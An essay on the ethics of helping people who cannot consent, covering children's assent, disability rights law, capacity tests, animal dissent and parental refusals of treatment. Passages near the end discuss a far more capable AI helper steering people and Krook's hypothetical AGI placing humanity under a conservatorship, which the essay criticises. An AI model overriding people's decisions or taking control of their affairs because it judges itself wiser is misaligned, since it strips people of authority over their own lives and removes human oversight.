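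Defenders of the view reply that people who cannot consent can still assent or dissent by showing that they are willing or unwilling. A toddler turns her head away from the spoon, and a man with dementia pushes a carer's hand off his arm. These signs could matter as evidence, because someone who pushes a hand away is probably in pain or frightened. They could also matter in their own right, because it is the man's arm and he does not want anyone to touch it. If dissent mattered only as evidence of pain, a helper who already knew that the treatment was painless could ignore it.

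A trustee cannot treat every sign of unwillingness as a veto. If the five-year-old pulls her arm away from the cure, she will die unless somebody persuades or holds her. The helper should put the syringe down if it contains the memory drug, because she can live well even if she gets that drug later or never. The more she would lose by going without, the stronger the reason for overruling her. Even with the cure, the helper should first try numbing cream, a story and a ten-minute wait.

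### Children's assent in research

Rules for medical research use signs of willingness as a check. US federal regulations require researchers to seek a parent's permission and the assent of any child capable of giving it. Assent means agreeing, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The board that reviews the study decides which children are capable, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. It can allow research without a child's assent if the study offers her an important medical benefit that she could not get elsewhere.

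The regulations don't specify an age for assent. The National Commission had recommended asking children for their assent from the age of seven, and treating a child's objection as binding unless the research offered that kind of benefit. The Declaration of Helsinki tells doctors to seek assent from anyone who can give it, and to respect dissent.

The bioethicists David Wendler and Seema Shah argued in 2003 that assent and dissent need different rules. A child who agrees to a study that cannot help her should understand that she is doing it for other people, and they thought most children could not understand this until about 14. But even a four-year-old can be miserable, so they argued that researchers should respect a child's dissent at any age in such a study. Treating the two differently is sensible, because a small child's agreement is often only obedience, while her distress is real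 whether or not she understands the study.

### Will and preferences

Many disabled people object to any rule that puts them in the same category as children. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives their objection legal force. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means they have the standing to hold rights and make legally effective decisions. States must give them the support they need to exercise that capacity.

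In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states must abolish systems in which one person decides for another, and replace them with support for people to make their own decisions. A man who cannot follow a tenancy agreement may be able to choose between two flats if a friend takes him to spend a day in each. If nobody can discover what he wants after a serious effort, the people around him should act on the "best interpretation" of his will and preferences rather than on his best interests.

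If the committee is right, people who hold the trustee view often mistake a lack of support for a lack of will. Many adults whom courts have declared incapable probably do lack support rather than a will. This is harder to believe of Joseph Saikewicz, because the best interpretation of his will would have been a guess about his welfare, like the Massachusetts court's.

Melvyn Freeman and colleagues criticised the committee in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), arguing that banning all involuntary treatment would leave some people with severe mental illness without care they badly needed, and so damage other rights the convention is meant to protect. The psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out in 2019 that a person's will, in the sense of her settled values, can conflict with her present preferences. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder asks her doctors to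 keep her in hospital if she becomes manic, but once manic she insists that she is fine and wants to go home. Doctors who are told to respect her "will and preferences" still have to choose which of the two to follow.

Someone also has to find out what the person wants. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) describes the case of Ava (as the judgment calls her), a young woman moving from an old guardianship system to one created by a 2015 Act. Her solicitor took instructions only from the official responsible for her, even on who should make decisions for her in future. There was some evidence that Ava wanted something different. The court held that she did not need a separate lawyer, but that the official had to ensure, as far as possible, that someone found out what she wanted and told the court, which must give effect to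 her wishes as far as practicable.

### Mr B's leg and EF's dialysis

English law keeps the best interests standard, but the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, which are sometimes decisive. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the infected leg of Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. Without the operation, he would soon die. The judge visited him in hospital and agreed that he lacked capacity. But Mr B firmly opposed the operation, and the judge refused to authorise it because forcing it on him would not have been in his best interests.

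A case ten years later had the opposite outcome. 39 Essex Chambers' *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust v EF & Ors* (2025) describes a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome and kidney failure who needed dialysis three times a week. EF missed many sessions and left many others early, which put him at risk of sudden death. His father, who had always looked after him, distrusted doctors and thought the dialysis was unnecessary. Earlier court orders had told the father to take EF to his appointments or let someone else take him, but he had not complied.

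In December 2025, Mr Justice McKendrick decided that EF should move to supported accommodation nearby, where he could get enough dialysis, and authorised depriving him of his liberty. According to Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection’s clear eyed assessment of parental commitment* (2026), the judge had to balance EF's right to family life against his right to life. Moving him was a serious step, because EF had already lost his mother and would now leave his remaining parent.

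EF's missed dialysis sessions were poor evidence of what he himself wanted, because he depended on his father, who thought EF did not need dialysis. Mr B, by contrast, had told the judge his wishes in person. Once EF lives with people who take him to every session, his behaviour there will be better evidence. If he settles, the staff can be more confident that the judge was right, but if he fights them three times a week for months, someone should ask the court to reconsider.

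### Agreeing to a locked door

People also show willingness by settling in somewhere. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) describes a hypothetical 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives in a care home behind a keypad door. Staff watch her around the clock, and she goes out only with them. She cannot decide where to live, but she calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave.

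Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that deprives someone of her liberty must follow a legal procedure and let her challenge the detention in court. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that these protections applied to anyone without capacity who was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if she was content and her living conditions were comfortable. Applications to authorise such arrangements in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the following year, and to about 300,000 a year by 2022–23. Assessors could not keep up, and the backlog passed 120,000.

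Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue guidance under which someone without capacity could validly consent to confinement by expressing her wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether this was lawful. On 2 June 2026, all seven justices held that it was and overruled *Cheshire West*. *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) holds that a person can give or withhold valid consent if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know whether she is happy with them and to communicate it. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, nobody should infer that she consents.

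Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that a person can consent in this sense without saying anything. If she understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object but does not, a court may treat her as having tacitly agreed. Her compliance counts for less if she is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. If she does object, and the conditions otherwise amount to detention, a court will usually find that she is deprived of her liberty.

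This kind of consent applies only to confinement. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* warns care providers that such consent does not count as consent to care or treatment, so a patient who is content to be confined has not thereby agreed to an injection.

The court was right that a woman who likes her home is in a different position from one who stands at the door begging to leave. But on the trustee view, unwillingness is a reason to stop or look more closely, whereas under the ruling, apparent willingness means that Article 5 no longer requires anyone to look. This is risky because someone who has spent decades in institutions may have learned not to complain, so she may lose the safeguard for the same reason she needs it. The justices pointed out that people in care have other protections, including independent reviews,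 but disability charities were still alarmed, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*.

One of the women in *Cheshire West*, known as MEG, shows how hard these signs are to read. She lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. Kelly and colleagues report that the court considered her happy enough there to have validly consented. It noted that she had shown no wish to leave, and that the drugs were not meant to stop her forming a view and did not seem to have done so. The court may be right, but a judge reading about her years later would find it hard to tell.

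Later cases have been more cautious about consent but have not necessarily restored the safeguard. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism who could express preferences. The judge was not satisfied that he understood his living arrangements well enough to consent to them, but still found that he was not deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions were protective and his life was relatively normal for someone with his needs. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that the same judge, in a case about twin sisters, considered what protection Article 8, the right to private and family life, gives people in this position.

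### Dependent agency

The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think people who cannot consent can do more than signal that something is wrong. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, and they borrow the idea of dependent agency from writers on disability. A person or an animal may have her own likes, attachments and projects but need help from others who know her well to express and act on them. A woman who does not speak may go limp whenever the bus to her day centre arrives, and her sister may be the only person who knows what that means.

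A trustee could decide what is good for this woman and then watch for protest. Donaldson and Kymlicka would want the people around her to find out what she likes by giving her things to try, and to keep doing so as her tastes change. This is much more work for the helpers, but they would notice if she was putting up with the day centre and would much rather be swimming.

Other philosophers have applied similar ideas to laboratory animals. In *Can a Chimp Say "No"?* (2014), Andrew Fenton argued that researchers should respect a chimpanzee's sustained dissent from harmful research, as they would a child's. Holly Kantin and David Wendler (2015) distinguished two kinds of reasons to take account of dissent. The first is based on welfare and applies to any animal used for research, because dissent often indicates distress. The second is based on agency, because some animals may have a claim to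 have their own choices respected. Kantin and Wendler thought chimpanzees were good candidates.

In *Interspecies justice* (2021), Richard Healey and Angie Pepper went further, arguing that animals sometimes have a right to self-determination even though they cannot exercise it by giving consent. Such a right seems to forbid even a friendly scratch behind the ears, because the animal can never waive it. They answered that an animal's willing participation can help make an interaction permissible. For example, if a dog pushes its head under someone's hand, the person stroking it is not imposing on it, even though the dog has not consented.

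The neuroscientist Gregory Berns has done research on roughly these terms. Around 2012, he and his colleagues trained dogs to lie still in an MRI scanner without sedation or restraints. The dogs practised in a mock scanner, learned to put their heads on a chin rest and wore ear protection against the noise. Their owners signed a form modelled on the consent form for children in research, and a dog that wanted to stop could walk out.

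This is close to making an animal an offer. The dog gets treats if it stays and loses only the treats if it leaves. It cannot understand what the research is for or weigh a risk it has never experienced, so its willingness could not justify anything dangerous. But it knows whether it likes being in the scanner, and it can end the session.

The sick fox is a harder case, because a wild fox will bite anyone who picks it up, whether they mean to help or harm it. Its biting shows that it hates being handled, which is a reason to be quick and gentle, but is almost no evidence about the injection.

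### When the helper controls the signs

A sign of willingness is useful only if an unwilling person or animal would be less likely to give it. Suppose half of all scanning sessions distress the dogs, and that dogs walk out of 80 per cent of the distressing sessions and 10 per cent of the others. If a dog stays, the chance that it is distressed falls from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. Now suppose a trainer uses so many treats and so much practice that dogs walk out of only 5 per cent of sessions, whether they are distressed or not. A dog that stays then still has a 50 per cent chance of being distressed, even though the record looks much better because fewer dogs walk out.

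Ramana Kumar raises a general form of this problem in *Consent across power differentials*, the post about the babysitter who can predict what a child will ask for. A helper may be more powerful because it is stronger, has more allies, thinks better or faster, or knows more. Kumar is most interested in helpers with no selfish motive, because the problem remains even if the helper acts out of love. He also thinks it is too simple to treat consent as one request and one answer. Respecting someone includes giving her room to complain, change her mind and notice things she missed at first.

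Ngo made a related point about animals. A much cleverer agent can get very different preferences out of a simple one by slightly changing what it sees, so the simple agent may have no definite preference to respect. Kumar considers this possibility too, and his best guess is that continuing dialogue within an inclusive community would then be what matters. He suspects the only real solution may be to reduce differences in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly.

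Some readers agreed. One compared the problem to the one powerful people face when they sincerely want honest advice. This reader argued that the safest course is to avoid having so much power, because telling flatterers not to flatter only gives them another thing to fake. Another replied that a difference in power often cannot, or should not, disappear, since a babysitter who gave up her power over the baby would be abandoning it.

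A third suggestion was that the stronger party should know less. Parents who don't read a teenager's diary, for example, are less tempted to meddle. This helps more than it first appears to, because the helper needs to know whether the five-year-old is allergic to the injection, but not which tone of voice would make her hold out her arm.

One reader wanted a superintelligence to build an accurate model of her, make it as capable as itself, and negotiate with it as an equal. The reply was that many people are hard to model, and that their wants are often indefinite, especially those of young children. It is unclear how accurate the model would have to be before negotiating with it was better than leaving the person alone. The superintelligence would also be negotiating with a party it had built itself.

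Another reply was that the helper should increase what the weaker party can do, by changing the world and by explaining how to use the options she already has. This works very well for the competent adult and a little for the five-year-old, but not for the fox.

The bluntest reply was that consent matters because people are usually the best judges of their own good, and that this stops being true when the helper is wise and kind enough. On this view, a babysitter should distract the baby before it reaches the stove. If someone can understand the options and wants to choose, the helper should let her. Otherwise, the helper may steer her towards what she would accept if she were as clever as the helper. The reply is right about the stove, but as a general rule it again relies on an agreement that nobody has made, under conditions that the helper is free to imagine. Ngo claimed that caring about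 welfare suits less capable beings, but Kumar was wary of this because it invites paternalism.

The helper can at least give up some of its control over the signs. It can say in advance what will count as a refusal, make leaving as easy as entering, and let someone else decide whether the dog is trying to leave. The helper should not choose that person, for the same reason that it should not choose a patient's proxy. A very able helper might learn to predict and influence that person too, but unlike the dog, she can discuss what she has seen with others.

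## Who counts as unable to consent

All five views concern people who cannot accept or refuse an offer of help. A helper who wrongly judges an adult unable to consent may override a refusal that should have been final. But if the helper treats a badly confused patient as competent, the patient may die because of a choice he did not understand.

### Four abilities, one decision at a time

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot do any one of the following:

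- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision, whether by talking, using sign language or in some other way.

The official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how a person decides. A person does not fail it just by making a foolish decision. Nobody may conclude that a person cannot understand the matter until someone has explained it in a way that suits him, for example in simple language. This rule matters a good deal for a very able helper, which could make almost anyone fail the test by explaining the cure badly.

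Many American doctors use a similar test, which *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) calls the "four abilities" model. The test is whether a patient can communicate a choice, understand the facts, appreciate what they mean for her, and reason about her options. A woman who can recite the facts about diabetes but does not believe she has it would fail on appreciation.

Both tests apply to one decision at a time, because some decisions are harder than others. Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. He cannot understand that a proposed cancer trial is meant to find out how toxic a drug is, and he is convinced that the drug will cure him. It seems right that someone else should help decide about the trial. But when a nurse offers him the choice of donating plasma, he forgets how it differs from donating blood before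 he can compare the two. Under the four abilities model, he therefore could not consent even to giving blood, which seems far too strict.

Doctors normally presume that a patient is competent until they have a reason to doubt it. Den Hartogh (2015) observes in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that doctors often begin to doubt it because the patient has refused their recommendation. Questioning only those who refuse looks biased, but den Hartogh thinks examining everybody would be much more paternalistic. A helper offering something dangerous could at least check people who accept as carefully as people who refuse. Otherwise it might not notice that a man with dementia who says yes to everything may be unable to consent.

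### A birthday instead of a test

A fixed age limit takes no account of a particular person's abilities. It is predictable and easy to apply, and officials cannot manipulate it to get the answer they want. This makes it suitable for voting, where a government that tested each voter's abilities might disqualify its opponents. It is less suitable for deciding whether a patient can consent to an operation, because a doctor has time to get to know the patient.

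English law mixes the two approaches. With one exception, the Act's powers do not cover people under 16, according to the text published by the Legal Action Group. Bromwich and Millum cite a study of consent to medical research that found children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent. The five-year-old is well below that age, so the difficult cases are older children and teenagers.

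In England, judges developed the test for whether a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, went to court over government guidance that let doctors prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' agreement. In 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that parents lose the right to decide about a treatment once their child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent". Competence depends on the treatment, so a thirteen-year-old might be able to consent to a filling but not to a heart transplant.

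### Accepting and refusing at fifteen

Lord Scarman's reasoning suggests that a competent child may refuse treatment as well as accept it, but the Court of Appeal took a different view in two cases. *Re R* (1991) concerned a 15-year-old girl who refused antipsychotic drugs during her lucid periods, and *Re W* (1992) concerned a 16-year-old girl with anorexia who refused to move to a specialist unit. The court authorised treatment for both, and Lord Donaldson said that it could do so even if the girl was competent. He compared consent to a flak jacket that protects a doctor from legal claims. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from a competent minor or from someone else with authority, such as the court. In 2021 the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges could overrule two Jehovah's Witnesses, aged 16 and 17, who had refused blood.

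The flak jacket comparison explains how a doctor can go ahead lawfully, but not why a girl's refusal should count for less than her agreement. A better argument is that a doctor offers her a treatment only after judging that it would be good for her. If she accepts carelessly, the doctor has still thought about it carefully, but nobody has checked a careless refusal, which may kill her. She will also be an adult within a few years, and can then refuse any treatment.

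In 1990 a judge authorised transfusions for a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia. The judge found him intelligent, but thought he had no real grasp of the pain and fear ahead of him. When the boy turned 18 he refused blood, and he died. Someone who thinks adults should keep a child's choices open can say that the court preserved this choice until he could make it with full authority. But he had also refused at 15, and in the meantime doctors repeatedly gave him transfusions that he believed were seriously wrong.

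The main argument against treating acceptance and refusal differently comes from the philosopher Mark Wicclair. In den Hartogh's version, someone has authority over a decision only if her answer counts whether it is yes or no. For example, a government with authority over the roads may tell people to drive on the left or on the right. If a girl's answer counts only when it is yes, she has no authority and only happens to agree with her doctor. So if she is not competent to refuse, she is not competent to accept either, and the doctor needs someone else's consent even if she changes her mind and accepts.

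This is a strong objection to Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who thought that the standard of competence should rise with the risk, and accepted that a patient might be competent to agree to an operation but not to refuse it. Bromwich and Millum add that dangerous decisions are not always hard. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, but she cannot follow the much less important question of whether an extra X-ray is worth its cost and its tiny risk of cancer. A test that became stricter as the danger rose might let her decide about the X-ray but not the surgery.

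The English courts can avoid this objection by accepting that a girl is still competent when she says no, and overruling her for her own good. But then they need a reason other than incompetence for overruling her when they would not overrule a competent adult.

### Permission without a veto

Bromwich and Millum, who are not writing about English law, offer one possible reason. They argue that competence combines two rights that people usually treat as one. The first is the power to give permission, which requires only the capacity to value things. As Jaworska argued, many people with Alzheimer's disease still have that capacity. The second is the right to make decisions without others overriding them for one's own good. This requires the capacity to be responsible for a decision, which includes knowing its likely consequences and the alternatives, and being able to reason about them.

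Someone may have the first right without the second. Medhi can give blood because he values helping people and donating won't harm him. He might also be able to give valid consent to the cancer trial, but others may still keep him out to protect him.

Bromwich and Millum apply the same idea to Donna Rayhons, who had severe dementia, lived in an Iowa nursing home and was visibly happy when her husband Henry visited. Prosecutors charged him with sexual abuse after a doctor agreed that she could no longer consent to sex. Henry denied the allegation and was acquitted because the prosecution could not prove that any sex had taken place. On their account, Donna may still have been able to consent, but her carers could have stepped in if sex with her husband distressed her.

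This would explain why a 12-year-old could agree to the cure without being able to refuse it, but it is much less convincing for a 17-year-old. England holds children criminally responsible from age ten, so it is odd to say that a girl who could be detained for robbing a shop cannot take responsibility for refusing a blood transfusion. Courts sentence teenagers more leniently than adults, which suggests that responsibility develops gradually. But then the weight of her refusal should also grow gradually, rather than jump on her eighteenth birthday.

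### Wikler's argument

So far the people judging competence have been adults of roughly average ability. In a 1979 article about paternalism towards people with mild intellectual disabilities, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would follow if someone much more able were judging them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults of average ability may manage some of the affairs of adults with mild intellectual disabilities.
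2. What justifies this is that people of average ability are better at seeing where a decision will lead, and can prevent serious mistakes.
3. A group of exceptionally gifted people would be better at this than people of average ability, perhaps by an equally large margin.
4. So the gifted group may manage the affairs of everyone else.

Few people of average ability would accept the conclusion. The usual reply is to reject the second step, on the grounds that competence is a threshold set by the task. Once a person passes it, someone else's greater ability gives them no authority over her. Suppose that choosing a pension takes an ability of 70 on an invented scale. An adult at 60 may need someone to choose for him. An adult at 100 can choose for herself, and a helper at 1,000 has no more right to choose her pension than a neighbour at 110 does.

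In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a paper on whether wiser people should have more political power, Estlund (2019) states the same condition. Interference can be justified if someone falls below a threshold of competence and interfering would prevent sufficiently serious errors. Being better at deciding than a "quite competent agent" is not enough to justify interfering with them.

The reply depends on a threshold, which den Hartogh wants to abandon. He thinks that whether to overrule someone depends on how much her decision would harm her, how important it is to her own values, how seriously overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can decide. This seems a fair description of what judges do with teenagers. But a very able helper would foresee far more harm than anyone else, so on his view it would find reasons to overrule competent adults much more often. A threshold protects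 them better because it does not depend on how much the helper can foresee.

### When the tasks get harder

A competence threshold protects people less if others can raise it. In a later essay, quoted at length in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009), Wikler observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, society's less able members become incompetent in it, and others then take away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler thinks people with enhanced intelligence could do the same to everyone else. According to Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), he tentatively concludes that in some circumstances the cognitively superior might even have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically.

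On the invented scale, abler people might redesign pensions so that choosing one required an ability of 150. The adult at 100 would then fall short, although she was no less able than before. The memory drug could have the same effect without anyone using force, once excellent memories were normal. A woman who had declined the drug might no longer be able to follow a contract or a medical explanation. The helper would have respected her refusal, but she could lose the authority to refuse other things because she had declined the drug.

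English law gives some protection against this, because the Act applies only to people whose difficulty comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A healthy adult who cannot follow a very complicated contract does not lack capacity. But doctors judge impairment partly by what is normal, and an ordinary memory might seem like an impairment if almost everyone else had a better one.

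The threshold reply therefore also needs the principle that people who make decisions harder for others should keep a simpler option available where they reasonably can. A duty to offer a simple pension alongside the complicated ones is much more modest than a natural right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that is bad for less talented people. Wikler rightly points out that nobody supposes such a right exists. A very able helper would also be better than anyone else at designing a simple pension.

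Hanson tests paternalists by asking whether, if their better judgement entitles them to run other people's lives, they would let people with greatly enhanced minds run theirs. A paternalist could consistently say yes, but anyone who says no should be careful not to declare other people incompetent too quickly.

### A conservatorship over humanity

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an artificial general intelligence that is far more capable than any human and acts in humanity's best interests. People leave more and more decisions to it because it decides better than they do. Eventually it places all of humanity under a conservatorship, the American arrangement in which a judge gives someone control over the finances or personal life of a person who cannot manage them alone. Krook opposes this because he thinks no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy.

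Krook's example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021 in which her father controlled much of her life and money. Krook uses her case to show how disempowering it is when someone else makes all of a person's decisions. The case is also a good argument for judging competence one decision at a time. Spears toured the world and performed complicated routines during those years, so she could probably make at least some decisions about her own life.

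Krook writes that the AI would be justified in taking over because people would make worse decisions than it would. This does not follow on the threshold view, under which a judge should appoint a conservator because someone cannot manage, not because the conservator would manage better. His argument that people lose skills they no longer use is more worrying, because even adults well above the threshold might eventually fall below it if they left every decision to an AI.

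Some people would welcome being steered. The reader of Kumar's post who thought a babysitter should distract a baby from the stove wanted similar treatment from a superintelligence devoted to the reader's good. The reader wanted it to keep them away from dangers too complex for humans to make informed decisions about.

Mill thought it right to stop a man about to step onto a collapsing bridge and make sure he knows the danger. Den Hartogh points out that the man will probably be glad once he hears the reason. But carers who stop a woman with dementia from cooking her own meals may be able to justify this only to other people, not to her. If a danger is too complex for anyone to grasp, protecting adults from it can't be justified to any of them either.

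However, people can often understand a warning without understanding the danger. A woman who knows nothing about engineering can still decide whether to believe a warning sign on a bridge. A superintelligence could tell her that something will probably kill her, that it cannot explain why in terms she would follow, and how often its past warnings were right. She can then decide whether to trust it. If she cannot tell whether the warning is honest, she also cannot tell whether the steering is well meant.

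A competent adult who agrees with Kumar's reader can also accept in advance an offer of steering that covers only certain kinds of danger, and cancel it if she changes her mind. Because skills fade, the agreement should lapse after a year or so unless she renews it, so that she has to reconsider it while she can still judge whether she wants it.

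## When parents refuse treatment for a child

The five-year-old will die without the injection. The helper has explained the cure to her mother and offered to cover the mother's costs, but the mother still refuses. The girl herself has not refused, but if her mother's refusal counts as hers, an offers-only agent cannot give the injection.

Courts have overruled parents like this one for generations, but they have found it harder to decide when a parent may refuse treatment. An agent that never uses force also needs to know what it may do about refusals that are not allowed.

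### Magazines and blood

In December 1941, Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness in Massachusetts, let Betty, her nine-year-old niece and ward, join her in offering religious magazines on the street. The state prosecuted Prince under its child labour laws, and in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) the US Supreme Court upheld her conviction. It held that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of children who are too young to choose for themselves.

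Betty was in little danger, and she believed she had a religious duty to be there. But judges later applied the same reasoning to children who were in danger. In Chicago in 1951, the parents of a newborn, Cheryl Labrenz, refused a transfusion on religious grounds, although a blood disease was destroying her red cells. A judge appointed a guardian, who agreed to the transfusion, and Cheryl recovered. Jehovah's Witnesses in Washington State later challenged the practice of overruling their refusals, and in 1968 the Supreme Court rejected the challenge, citing *Prince*.

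Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, reports that doctors and courts now consistently agree that the state may step in when Jehovah's Witness parents refuse blood for a child who would otherwise die, or when Christian Science parents refuse insulin for a child with diabetes.

Courts are more reluctant to order treatment that is itself dangerous. Colin Newmark, a small boy in Delaware, had Burkitt's lymphoma, an aggressive cancer. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy, which offered him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival and might have killed him. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld their refusal, and he died soon afterwards. Diekema calculates that the refusal raised his chance of dying from about 60 per cent to 100. Many parents would accept some terrible months for that chance of a whole life, so the decision is hard to defend. But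 a judge may reasonably hesitate more over a treatment that could kill a child than over a transfusion.

### Children who never reached a judge

A judge can protect a child only if somebody reports the case. In *Child Fatalities From Religion-Motivated Medical Neglect* (1998), the paediatrician Seth Asser and the campaigner Rita Swan examined the deaths of 172 American children between 1975 and 1995 whose families had relied on faith healing instead of medicine. They judged that 140 had conditions with a survival rate above 90 per cent under ordinary medical care, and another 18 had conditions with a rate above 50 per cent. One two-year-old choked on a piece of banana and showed signs of life for nearly an hour while her parents called people to pray.

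These figures do not show how dangerous it is to grow up in such a family, because Asser and Swan collected deaths without counting the children who recovered. Swan was not neutral either. She had left Christian Science after her son died of meningitis, and many of the cases came from the files of the organisation she founded. Even so, the cases can establish that these children died and that most of them could easily have lived.

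These parents knew that doctors existed and chose prayer, so they had, in effect, already declined an offer. They might well have refused a better cure too, which is worrying for an offers-only agent.

American law has partly protected parents who refuse treatment for religious reasons. From 1974 the federal government required states that wanted certain child-protection grants to have a religious exemption in their neglect laws. It dropped the requirement in 1983, but many states kept the exemption. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 34 states had one in their civil child-abuse laws, and at least six had one that covered manslaughter. Oregon abolished faith healing as a defence to homicide in 2011, after a series of deaths in one church.

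Many of these exemptions protect parents from blame but still let judges order treatment. However, a neighbour who thinks the law allows prayer instead of insulin has less reason to report an untreated child.

### Diekema's harm threshold

Diekema's example of the trip for coffee showed how seldom anyone expects parents to do what is strictly best. He also has other reasons for rejecting best interests as a test for overruling them. The test works well when a safe treatment would save a child's life, but it is much less clear about whether to repair a cleft lip. It also does not settle whose idea of the child's good should prevail. Jehovah's Witness parents may sincerely believe that a transfusion would cost their son his salvation, and if they are right, refusing it is the best thing they can do for him. Doctors may focus on survival and underestimate how much cancer treatment makes a child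 suffer.

He proposes a harm threshold instead, meaning a level of expected harm at which the state may overrule a parent. It builds on Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, since a mother who refuses a cure for her daughter is deciding about another person. Diekema would consider ordering treatment only if the answer to all eight of these questions is yes:

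1. Does the refusal put the child at significant risk of serious harm?
2. Is the harm so close that someone must act now?
3. Is the treatment necessary to prevent it?
4. Has the treatment been shown to work?
5. Is the treatment free of serious risk, and is its balance of benefit over burden much better than that of the parents' choice?
6. Have people looked for a less intrusive option that the parents would find more acceptable, and found none that prevents the harm?
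7. Would the state do the same in every similar case?
8. Would most parents think that the state had acted reasonably?

The five-year-old's cure passes nearly all of these easily, but it may not pass the second if the disease will take two years to kill her. Diekema would then postpone any intervention and keep talking to her mother. That makes sense, because two years is a long time to change someone's mind, whereas Colin's doctors could wait only a few days. But if the cure works less well with every month of delay, the time to act comes long before the girl is dying.

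Diekema accepts that people will always have to interpret "significant" and "serious", but thinks his threshold at least makes them argue about the right thing. This is a fair reply to the charge that these words are as vague as "best". It does not answer his own objection about values, because the Witness parents also think they are preventing a serious harm, one far worse than death. Under his seventh condition, the parents' reasons don't matter. A parent who refuses blood for fear of infection is treated the same as one who refuses it for fear of damnation, because the child would die in either case.

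A court that orders a blood transfusion against the parents' wishes puts the state's idea of harm above theirs, which needs a defence. A good one is that the transfusion keeps the child's choices open, since he can still refuse blood at twenty. This would not persuade parents who think the transfusion itself harms him irreparably, but they are asking the court to let him die for a belief he is too young to hold.

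### The space between best and harmful

Defenders of best interests also object to the threshold. In *Harm isn't all you need*, Wilkinson and Nair (2016) report the ethicist Giles Birchley's objections that the threshold is too narrow, that it is indeterminate, and that talk of harm has negative connotations. Telling parents that they are harming their daughter, for example, is unlikely to start a useful conversation. Birchley would rather clarify the values that belong in a judgement of best interests.

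The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, a leading defender of best interests, would not let the state overrule parents just because they had failed to choose the best treatment. The state must first show that the child has suffered serious harm or is in danger of it. A court asks what would be best for the child only after that, and it may still consider other people's needs. Diekema objects that this is a harm threshold under another name. He is right about the first step, but a court that has decided to intervene must still choose a treatment, and more than one may prevent serious harm.

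A strict best interests test would overrule parents whenever their choice is worse for the child than the best available option, while a harm threshold would overrule them only when their choice would result in serious harm. Since the best option is above the harm threshold, any choice that falls below the threshold also fails the strict test, as Wilkinson and Nair point out. The tests therefore disagree only about choices that are worse than the best option but avoid serious harm. The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam calls this range the zone of parental discretion, where parents may choose something less than ideal and doctors should tolerate it.

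Suppose a seven-year-old is bleeding heavily after a car crash and his parents refuse a transfusion. He will probably die without it and probably recover fully with it. So *v* is far below both *h* and *m*, and both tests support the transfusion.

The tests give different answers about the vitamin K injection that hospitals offer newborn babies, who have very little of this vitamin, which blood needs to clot. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that, without the injection, between one baby in 14,000 and one in 25,000 will have a dangerous bleed after the first week, and says that about one in five of those babies dies. Refusing the injection therefore creates a risk of death between one in 70,000 and one in 125,000. The injection is cheap and very safe, so it is clearly in the baby's best interests. But a risk of about one in 100,000 is hardly "significant", and Diekema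 thinks that refusing a routine vaccine rarely crosses his threshold for much the same reason.

Kristan Scott and colleagues, in a 2025 research letter in JAMA covering more than five million American births, found that the share of babies with no recorded vitamin K injection rose from about 2.9 per cent in 2017 to about 5.2 per cent in 2024. Some of those parents may not have refused, and some doses may have gone unrecorded. But if 5.2 per cent of the about 3.6 million babies born each year went without the injection, that would be roughly 190,000 babies, of whom about two would die and others would survive with brain damage.

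No single family's refusal comes close to the threshold for overriding parents, although the deaths are predictable across all the families who refuse. Forcing the injection on 190,000 babies to save two would mean a very large number of confrontations, and might lead some parents to avoid hospitals altogether. Although the babies who die will not have agreed to the threshold, following it is better here.

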